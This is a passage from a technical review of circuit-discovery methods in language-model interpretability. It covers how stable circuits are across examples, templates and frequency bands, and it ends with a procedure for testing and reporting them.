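The size of the units in a circuit also affects how often they recur. Li and Subramani measured this with the same circuits they used to compare EAP-IG and RelP. Each example's circuit was its top 10% of units, and the task circuit contained the units found in the circuits of at least half of the 1,000 examples. They defined reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task circuit. If an example's circuit has 23 components and the task circuit includes 20 of them, the share for that example is 87%.

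| Units | Number in the models | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 234–1,188 | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | 229,376–350,208 | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The same contrast appears with both formulas, so it probably isn't specific to EAP-IG. With EAP-IG, an average of 38.5% of each example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits of all 1,000 examples. For neurons, reuse was effectively zero even when Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in the circuits of only 85% of the examples.

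Two examples can share far more than 4% of their neurons even when the reuse figure is that low. Suppose each example draws its 10% at random from a pool containing a quarter of the model's neurons. Each neuron in the pool appears in 40% of the examples, so none reaches the 50% threshold and reuse is zero. Yet any two examples share 40% of their selected neurons on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.25. Reporting both reuse and the overlap between pairs of examples would avoid this ambiguity.

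One reason to expect neurons to recur less than blocks is that a block's score averages out variation among its neurons. The last operation in an MLP block is linear, so under these formulas the score of the block's output is the sum of its neurons' scores. Suppose 100 neurons each have an average score of 0.01 and a CV of 2, and they vary independently. The block then has an average score of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives a CV of 0.2. The block can therefore rank near the top on every example even when different neurons produce the effect each time.

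Different examples may also require different neurons. In addition problems, for instance, the same MLP block might process every pair of numbers while some of its neurons respond only to particular digits. Li and Subramani relate the contrast to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two examples can then appear to share a block while using different features in it.

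A third reason is that many neurons fall near the cut-off. The top 10% contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, and many of them probably have tiny effects, so small variations can change their order. Smaller circuits would contain fewer such neurons, but neurons recurred much less than components at every circuit size from 1% to 30%, so this reason can't explain the whole difference.

Li and Subramani also tested better-defined units in Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. The features recurred slightly more often than neurons on five of the six tasks, but far less often than heads and MLP blocks.

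On most tasks, zeroing the recurring neurons reduced accuracy more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons, although on IOI it had little effect. A researcher can therefore report the recurring neurons as a partial circuit, along with the share of each example's circuit that they cover.

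## Changes of wording and of task

Two samples from the same dataset usually share sentence frames. But a claim about how a model handles subject-verb agreement also covers sentences in other frames, so the circuit has to hold across changes of wording as well as changes of sample.

### Circuits for single prompts

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in different templates. They scored every edge of GPT-2 small by conductance and chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1. When they compared every pair of circuits, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

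They report that circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and for all three tasks in Pythia-160M. The evidence is weakest for IOI in GPT-2 small, where the circuits don't reproduce the behaviour very well. Even with 6,000 edges, about 18% of the model's total, the average gap from perfect faithfulness was above 0.2.

The two groups may result from the position of the noun that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. In six of the 15 agreement templates, that noun is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" and "The teachers the parents". The model predicts the verb from that position, so no attention head has to bring the noun's number from elsewhere. In the other nine templates, the noun comes earlier, and a head has to carry its number forward. This is a conjecture, and Wu and colleagues say there is no principled way yet to determine which templates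 share a circuit.

They also tested one prompt's circuit on another prompt. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", with "The senator likes" in the corrupted version. The second was "The teachers the parent". The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, and their Jaccard index was 0.126, which corresponds to 164 shared edges. The table shows the output measure, which is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

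| What runs on the clean prompt | "The senators like …" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the negative value that the senators circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the circuit may only have failed to transmit the difference between "parent" and "parents". Everything outside the circuit carries corrupted activations, so a circuit that contributed nothing would leave the measure at its value on the corrupted prompt. Wu and colleagues don't report that value, but it is normally negative, because the other verb form is correct for that prompt. The teachers circuit, by contrast, worked fairly well on the senators prompt, despite the small overlap.

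### Prompt families without corrupted prompts

The grouping could also depend on how the researchers corrupted each template. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this problem with a method called ACC++, which needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. It explains why a head attends from one token to another:

1. Split the residual stream at each of the two tokens into the outputs of earlier components.
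2. Split each output into the directions that the head's queries or keys can read. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the signals by integrated gradients and remove them one at a time, recomputing the attention after each removal, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold.
4. Add the removed signals to the circuit as edges, and repeat the process for the heads that sent them.

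For IOI, the circuits again formed clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary") in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. So template dependence takes different forms in different models, and it is not just a side effect of EAP or of the corrupted prompts.

ACC++ can distinguish circuits that EAP would treat as the same, because an ACC++ edge includes a direction as well as a pair of components. When Franco and colleagues translated IOI into other languages, the model reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them. An EAP circuit would show the shared components but not the change in signal.

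### Why paraphrased datasets still agree

Méloux and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they paraphrased their prompts, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.799. This average covers IOI in three models and greater-than in two. For the same five combinations, circuits from freshly generated datasets had an average of 0.75, so paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than new data did. (Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, which these averages don't support.)

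Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Méloux and colleagues considered the agreement prompts too simple and did not paraphrase them. Agreement is the task on which GPT-2 small's templates split into two groups with almost no overlap.

The studies also build their circuits differently. Méloux and colleagues average each edge's scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges, and an average can be stable even if no prompt works that way. Suppose template A relies on edges P and Q, template B relies on R and S, and both make slight use of T:

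| Edge | Score on template A | Score on template B | Average over an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| R | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| S | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| T | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If a circuit is limited to two edges, the circuits for the two templates are {P, Q} and {R, S}, which have a Jaccard index of 0. The circuit for the mixed dataset is {P, R}, and it stays the same when template A supplies between 37.5% and 62.5% of the prompts. A random sample of 100 prompts from an equal mix falls in this range about 99% of the time. The mixed circuit is almost perfectly stable, yet it contains only half of the edges each template needs. If the limit is four edges, the mixed circuit becomes {P, Q, R, S}, which works on both templates but looks like a single mechanism with four parts.

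The mathematics of gradient scores leads to the same point. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so averaging an edge's scores over prompts gives the same result as scoring the edge once on the average output measure:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_e(M_i)=s_e\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n M_i\right),$$

where $M_i$ is the output measure on prompt pair $i$ and $s_e$ is the score of edge $e$ when the model processes all the pairs side by side. The averaged scores describe the model's total behaviour on the dataset, and prompts on which the measure changes a lot count for more.

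The two findings are therefore compatible if the paraphrased datasets each contained a similar mix of sentence frames. A direct test would compute the overlap between datasets and the overlap between templates on the same prompts.

### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show that real circuits can combine mechanisms like this. They mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal numbers and ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges. One task was addition and the other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in one of them.

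| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore no evidence that the model processes all the prompts in that dataset in the same way.

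Because all three circuits are the same size, these percentages also mean that the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It is still just as faithful on addition, so many of the other 57% were apparently either unnecessary or replaceable by other edges.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They tested each circuit on other variants of its task, and counted it as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

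| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **136** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The totals mostly describe entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs. The test is also strict. With noise of 0.05, if a variant's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95, another circuit with 0.88 fails even though it still explains most of the behaviour. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, and four of them come from IOI. On addition, changing the form of the problem had less effect, but five pairs from one model are too few to support a firm conclusion.

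Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and only somewhat lower, at 0.45, for pairs that did not transfer either way.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. They score every edge on each prompt, cluster the prompts by their patterns of scores and find one circuit per cluster. These circuits were faithful to different sets of prompts, but the researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right. An edge's score can double from one prompt to the next without the mechanism changing, so clustering raw scores could group prompts by the size of their scores instead of by mechanism. Clustering the edges' ranks, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues plotted, reduces this risk.

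Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited. However, unlimited templates don't require unlimited circuits. Their own agreement templates formed only two groups, and all the variants of sequence completion could share a circuit. They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would be useful for describing a model, but a circuit would then explain the whole task by definition. Researchers would still have to find out which ordinary sentences belong to the task.

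### Does sparse training merge the circuits?

If template dependence is a property of the model, a different kind of training might remove it. Gao and colleagues had trained transformers on computer code with most weights fixed at zero, which produced smaller circuits. Wu and colleagues asked whether the circuits were smaller because the models had merged the separate mechanisms for different templates.

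In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it has to predict what follows `else` or `elif` in Python. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits for prompts in different templates. Each circuit contains about 5.2% of the model's edges.

| Model | Quotation marks | `else` and `elif` |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
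| Sparse, 3.7 million nonzero weights | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million nonzero weights | 0.342 | 0.450 |
| Dense | 0.369 | 0.393 |

Overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls. But the dense model in the table is the closest match in performance to the sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights, and the sparse model has a lower overlap on one task and practically the same overlap on the other. Limiting the activations as well reduced the overlap further, to 0.26 and 0.33 in one version of that model. (These activation limits make the output jump, and conductance can't measure jumps, so the last comparison is less certain.)

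The overlap between the circuits for the two different tasks also rose as the weights became sparser, reaching about the level seen between quotation-mark templates. Wu and colleagues suggest that each component may have taken on more roles, rather than the model finding one algorithm for all templates. A simpler explanation may be that a sparser model has fewer working connections, so a circuit with a fixed share of the edges covers a larger share of them, and any two circuits tend to overlap more. Either way, these results are not evidence that sparse training merges template circuits.

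### Length and position

Rewording a sentence usually moves its words to different positions. Standard EAP ignores this, because it gives each edge a single score by adding up the contributions from all token positions:

$$s_e=\sum_t (z'_{u,t}-z_{u,t})\cdot\nabla_{v,t}M.$$

If an edge contributes 0.8 at the subject of a sentence and −0.7 at the final word, these sum to a score of only 0.1, and the edge may drop out of the circuit. Conversely, an edge that matters at just one position carries clean activations at every position once it enters the circuit, including positions where it does something unrelated to the task.

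Separate scores for each position would solve this only if the same position means the same thing in every prompt. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is the tenth token, counting commas. In "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John said to", it is the thirteenth. Averaging the scores at position 10 would combine the score for a name with the score for a comma.

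Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*. They extend EAP to score edges separately by position, and they align the prompts with a schema, a list of labelled spans such as "first name", "second name" and "repeated name". Each prompt's tokens are assigned to these spans, which can differ in length, and the scores are combined by span instead of by token number. They report smaller circuits than methods that ignore position, at the same level of faithfulness. However, their method has more possible edges, more of which are likely to fall near the cut-off, and its result also depends on how the researcher divides up the sentence.

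Some effects of position have causes other than misaligned tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues varied which entity in a list the prompt asked about. The circuit for the first entity had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. The edges of circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth. These edges carry no position labels, so an edge with the same function at a different token would still count as the same edge. The model therefore seems to use partly different components depending on where the answer is.

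### When the formula fails on only some inputs

EAP can also find different circuits for two templates because its gradient estimate is accurate on one and inaccurate on the other. In the earlier example of a head with two keys, patching changed the difference between the attention scores from 5 to −1. The true effect was −0.724, but the gradient estimate was only −0.040. Suppose that on another template the same head's attention is more evenly split between the keys, and patching changes the difference from 0.5 to −0.5. The true effect is then −0.245 and the estimate is −0.235, an error of 4%. An analyst using EAP would conclude that the head matters only on the second template, although it matters more on the first.

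The accuracy of attribution patching varies a great deal between tasks. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, plain EAP produced much less faithful circuits for IOI than for greater-than. *Beyond Patching* also found differences between tasks when it ranked GPT-2 small's heads on six tasks. One simple ranking used how consistently the gradient for a head's weights pointed in the same direction across prompts. It was no better than a random order over most circuit sizes on country capitals, greater-than, gender bias and one version of agreement. This shows that success on one task is weak evidence that a gradient method will work on another, although it does not test EAP itself because the ranking uses no activation difference.

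Before concluding that a model uses different mechanisms for two templates, a researcher should therefore patch the edges that appear in only one of the circuits, using prompts from both templates. If the edges' real effects are similar on both, the attribution formula caused the difference between the circuits.

### Spectral circuit analysis

*Beyond Patching* proposes using paraphrases to find the circuit in the first place. Its method, spectral circuit analysis (SCA), looks for directions that recur in the gradients for many prompts:

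1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the five paraphrases.
2. Divide the weights into blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer. For each block, stack the 100 average gradients and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of their combined size. Keep enough directions to cover 95% of the total squared size.
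3. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by multiplying two numbers. One is its share of the directions kept for its block, adjusted for its number of weights. The other is the consistency of the block's gradients.

With $g_i$ for a block's average gradient on example $i$, the consistency is

$$\left\|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}\right\|.$$

It is 1 if all the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. For the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 0.99.

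SCA ranks heads without corrupted prompts, although the researcher still has to specify the right and wrong answers. The study tested the ranking by patching GPT-2 small's highest-ranked heads and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. Across six tasks, SCA performed about as well as EAP and EAP-IG, and within the first ten heads it did better than both on every task except IOI and greater-than. Its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand, as did EAP-IG's. In Pythia-160M, SCA's reported results were comparable to or better than EAP's. Both models are small, and the test measures whether the heads matter but not whether the same heads would rank highest with a new set of paraphrases.

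SCA also has the problem with averages, because its first step averages gradients over paraphrases. If the model uses different heads for two phrasings, the average gradient includes both sets. The study's measurements suggest that this matters more for some tasks than others. The study divided the typical distance between gradients for paraphrases of one example by the distance between the averages for different examples. The ratio was 0.19 for agreement, 0.57 for IOI and 0.81 for a task about the colours of objects. On the last task, rewording a prompt changed the gradient almost as much as switching to a different example.

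The study also compared the directions for 12 tasks to find which components GPT-2 small reuses when the task changes. Nine heads in the first three layers seemed to serve every task. To test them, the study kept only the part of the residual stream along their directions, and the output measure improved on all 12 tasks. More specialised heads appeared mainly from layer 7 onwards.

The evidence for specialisation is less clear. According to the text, two heads identified with comparing numbers had a significant effect only on the two versions of greater-than, where they raised the output measure by 0.32 and 0.40. But in the detailed results, they also lowered it by 0.50 on IOI, far outside the range for random sets of the same size. Two heads assigned to agreement raised the measure by 0.53 to 0.80 on agreement tasks but by 2.20 on gender bias. These heads may detect a feature that several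 tasks depend on, such as whether a noun is singular or which person a sentence is about, in which case naming them after one task would be misleading.

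## Whether circuits that look different work differently

Circuits for two kinds of prompt may share few edges because the model handles the prompts differently. They may also share few edges because the model has several routes to the same answer and the selection procedure kept a different one each time. The Jaccard index can be equally low in both cases.

Suppose edges P and Q carry the same information, so that either is enough for the right answer, and ACDC tests P first. ACDC tests edges one at a time by activation patching and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than 0.10.

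| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change from removing P | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Decision on P | Remove | Keep |
| Change from then removing Q | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Decision on Q | Keep | Remove |
| Circuit | {Q} | {P} |

The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, although the model works in the same way on both datasets and either circuit would work for both. Gradient methods score every edge before selecting any, so selecting one edge can't change another's score. But if edges P and Q are both near the cut-off, a small change in the data can still determine which one is selected.

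### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether different circuits use different mechanisms. It keeps the task fixed and varies only how common the words are in the model's training text. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the final five.

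The words came from four frequency bands, matched for word length. A control condition mixed the bands and drew each word in proportion to its frequency. The researchers ran ACDC on three datasets per condition for each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In the four largest models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band.

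| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Low overlap between ACDC circuits for different bands is weak evidence that a model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, running ACDC once per band gives circuits that overlap by about 0.37, but two circuits for the *same* band overlap by only 0.385. The gap between the two overlaps is statistically clear in every model, so the band does affect which edges ACDC selects, but this effect is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The circuits also work almost as well on the other bands as on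 their own.

Much of each circuit consists of edges that recur across conditions. Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges that appeared in all five conditions. This strict core recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This larger core still varies somewhat from band to band, with an average overlap of 0.66 between bands in Pythia-1.4B.

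The strict core contains most of the known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads attend to the previous token, and others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Most edges found in only one condition were attention edges, and about 90% of them appeared in just one of that condition's three runs.

Makou and colleagues also report that these single-condition edges help other bands 81–97% as much as their own, but this figure probably describes a larger set of edges. In every model, the reported accuracy gain equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet Makou and colleagues state elsewhere that single-condition edges add almost nothing. They seem to have added every edge outside the strict core, which would make the figure another version of the transfer results in the table.

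### What the tests could have missed

The transfer test found an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all five models. It had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, and could easily have missed a smaller one.

Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their use of corrupted activations outside the circuit, because it disappeared when they used zeros. The evidence for this is thin, since with zeros the circuits in the three largest models hardly worked, and there was almost nothing to compare. With mean activations, the advantage was 1.5 to 6.9 points. This was no longer significant, but in the three largest models it was larger than with corrupted activations. The study therefore rules out a large degree of specialisation by frequency, but not a small one.

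A test that finds no specialisation is more convincing if it can find specialisation that is known to exist. The researchers trained ten small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table memorised in training, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Seven models learned to do both. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, which confirmed that the two tasks used different parts of the model.

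The same procedure separated the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between datasets. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the procedure can detect separate mechanisms when they are split unusually cleanly between attention and MLP blocks, but two mechanisms in a pretrained model could share many more components.

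In another test, Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a different prompt. In models above 70 million parameters, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. Copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for every band, but is weaker evidence of how the model computes it.

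The researchers read off the model's prediction at each layer and found that it settled later for rare words, at 78–90% of the model's depth, than for common ones, at 61–72%. The circuits transfer despite this delay.

### Does this apply to gradient methods?

ACDC tests edges by patching them directly, so most of these results apply to gradient methods only by inference. Makou and colleagues made one direct check by running EAP-IG on the same 75 combinations of model, condition and dataset. With as many edges as the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG's circuits were only 2–24% accurate, too low for a useful comparison. They needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover about half of the model's accuracy or more. At that size, they were 0.8 to 4.6 points more accurate on their own band than on the others, similar to the difference for ACDC.

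EAP-IG scores also help explain why the ACDC circuits differed. The researchers ranked all edges by these scores and set the cut-off at the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. Depending on the model, 59–84% of the single-condition edges fell below the cut-off, while the median edge in the strict core ranked in the top half of those above it. The edges that changed from band to band were therefore mostly marginal, as in the example with P and Q.

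### The same test on subject-verb agreement

Makou and colleagues repeated the main analyses on prompts where the model chooses between "is" and "are" and a noun of the opposite number separates the subject from the verb. They could match word length in only three of the bands. Circuits transferred well across these three, with an own-band advantage of 0.2 to 1.9 points that was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of the circuits' accuracy.

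This replication supports the finding that runs can select different edges without changing what the circuit does. It is weaker evidence about frequency, because circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. In Pythia-410M, overlap was higher between bands (0.69) than within them (0.63). If changing the frequency band hardly changes the circuit, there is little structural difference to explain with a transfer test.

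### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges the researcher leaves intact. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean activations, while in source-level evaluation, all of a component's outgoing edges do if the circuit contains any of them. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so selecting one can leave the other 408 intact as well.

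In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core had an accuracy of about 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, an increase of 85 points. The increase was smaller in the other models, down to 22 points in Pythia-70M. The strict core is incomplete by design. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already had an accuracy of 88% at the edge level, so evaluating them at the source level could have added at most 12 points.

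Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If one circuit contains an edge from head A to head B and another contains an edge from A to C, both tests keep all of A's outgoing edges. Good transfer is then weak evidence about the specific edges in either circuit. Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness at the level of edges, which avoids this problem, but studies that keep or remove whole heads still have it.

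### Circuits that recur but do not belong to the task

High overlap can also mislead, because the shared units may matter just as much for other tasks. Li and Subramani found that heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task much more than neurons do. They then tested whether the recurring units matter more for that task than for others, using a specificity gap: the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing the circuits of the other five tasks. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

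| Units | Formula | Gap with zeros | Gap with mean activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, removing another task's component circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. With RelP, the gap between the two averaged 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. A list of components can therefore be very stable across examples because the model needs those components for almost any text, so stability alone does not show that a circuit is specific to its task.

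The gap may be small partly because removing any of these circuits does so much damage. EAP-IG's circuits for the Gemma models contain most of the models' MLP blocks, and a model without those blocks may fail at every task. Accuracy would then be close to its minimum whether the circuit removed was the task's own or another's. The result shows that circuits of this kind don't isolate a task, but the model may still have task-specific components.

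Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components exclusive to one of them. For five of the six tasks, this damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

Running a circuit alone and removing it from the model can lead to different conclusions about whether it is specific to a task. Rai and colleagues' addition circuit failed on entity binding when run alone because it lacked something that entity binding needs. Removing the circuit might still damage entity binding, because the circuit also contains general-purpose components. A claim that a circuit is specific to a task is safer when both tests support it.

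### Extreme faithfulness on single prompts

A reasonable circuit can also appear to fail on a new prompt because faithfulness is calculated by dividing by the full model's effect, which is close to zero for some prompts. This effect is the change in the output measure from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's effect | 0.400 | 0.002 |
| Circuit's effect | 0.340 | 0.032 |
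| Absolute error | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Faithfulness | 0.85 | 16 |

The circuit's error on prompt B is half its error on prompt A, but its faithfulness on B is 16, when the ideal is 1. Averaging the two faithfulness values gives 8.4. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 0.372/0.402, or 0.93, which describes the circuit much better.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a case from subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Faithfulness for one prompt was about 20 away from its ideal value, while most prompts in the same template had good scores. Wu and colleagues had found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging scores across prompts did not cause the failure. Faithfulness varied widely and erratically with circuit size. The distance from the ideal was only 0.27 with 31 edges, but it reached about 80 with a larger circuit.

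The worst values usually came from prompts like prompt B, even though absolute errors tended to be smaller on these prompts. Division by a small number partly explains this. Edge scores are also more evenly spread on them, so a circuit of fixed size includes a smaller share of the total score. For example, the strongest 800 edges might account for 0.80 of a total score of 1.00 (80%) on one prompt, but only 0.10 of 0.20 (50%) on another.

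Wu and colleagues conclude that this variation is largely harmless. It doesn't seem to be a reason to reject a circuit, but a small absolute error on such prompts isn't evidence for the circuit either. On prompt B, an empty circuit would have an effect of 0 and an error of 0.002, which is smaller than the real circuit's error.

### How to run a transfer test

The following procedure combines the design of the frequency study with these precautions:

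1. **Check the behaviour.** Confirm that the full model performs the task in both conditions and that the output measure changes clearly between the clean and corrupted prompts.
2. **Repeat the discovery.** Find at least three circuits per condition, each from a different dataset, with the same formula and output measure. Use the same circuit size or the same threshold throughout.
3. **Compare overlaps.** Calculate the overlap between conditions and the overlap between repeated runs within each condition.
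4. **Test every circuit on every condition.** Use new prompts and edge-level evaluation. Add up effects before dividing, or use accuracy.
5. **Calculate the own-condition advantage.** Subtract the average result on other conditions from the average result on the circuits' own conditions, and estimate the smallest advantage the test could detect.
6. **Include a contrast.** Run the circuits on an unrelated task as well, to check that the test can fail and that the circuits are not just general-purpose machinery.

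Filling in the whole grid in step 4 is important because a single failed transfer can be misleading. The accuracies below are invented.

| Circuit found on | Case 1, rare words | Case 1, common words | Case 2, rare words | Case 2, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 84% | 92% | 90% | 55% |
| Common words | 72% | 80% | 55% | 90% |

In case 1, the common-word circuit is 12 points less accurate than the rare-word circuit on both common and rare words, so its accuracy of only 72% on rare words is a sign of a weaker circuit, not a separate mechanism. The two circuits average 82% both on their own conditions and on each other's. In case 2, each circuit is 35 points better on its own condition, as we would expect if the mechanisms were separate.

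Makou and colleagues found something like case 1 in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. The rare-word circuits were larger, which probably explains most of the difference.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Overlap is lower between conditions than within them, but circuits transfer both ways | The runs selected interchangeable edges, and there is no evidence of separate mechanisms |
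| Overlap is lower between conditions, and transfer fails both ways | The conditions probably use different mechanisms, unless the formula was inaccurate on one of them |
| Transfer fails in one direction only | One circuit may be more complete, or one condition may need extra components, so repeat the test at equal faithfulness |
| Overlap is as high between conditions as within them, and circuits transfer | The change of condition makes no detectable difference |
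| Overlap is high but transfer fails | A few missing edges matter a great deal, or the same edges carry different information |
| Circuits also work on the unrelated task | The circuits mostly contain general-purpose components |
| Circuits fail on their own condition | The test can't settle the question |

Even successful transfer in both directions doesn't prove that the model uses a single mechanism. A large circuit can work on both conditions because it contains two mechanisms, as the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding did. Repeating the test with the smallest circuits that are still faithful makes this less likely. Circuits that ignore token positions can also transfer without a shared mechanism, because the two conditions may use the same edge at different positions.

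The nearly disjoint template groups for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small are a good candidate for the full test. Wu and colleagues describe a circuit from one prompt that failed on another, but one failed transfer isn't enough to determine whether the two groups work differently.

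## Testing whether a circuit is stable enough to report

A researcher who publishes a circuit should know how much of it would stay the same under a new sample of prompts, a different attribution formula or a change of wording. The eight steps below test this. Their order matters because an early failure can make later steps pointless. For example, if activation patching shows that the scores are wrong, there is no reason to measure their stability.

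### Step 1: State the claim and its scope

Researchers make several kinds of claim about circuits, and each depends on different tests.

| Claim | Tests it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| These edges are enough to reproduce the behaviour | Faithfulness on held-out prompts, compared with random circuits |
| These particular edges make up the circuit | Activation patching, bootstrap, second formula |
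| The model handles two kinds of sentence in the same way | Comparison of templates, transfer test |
| The circuit serves this task and not others | Running and removing the circuit on unrelated tasks |

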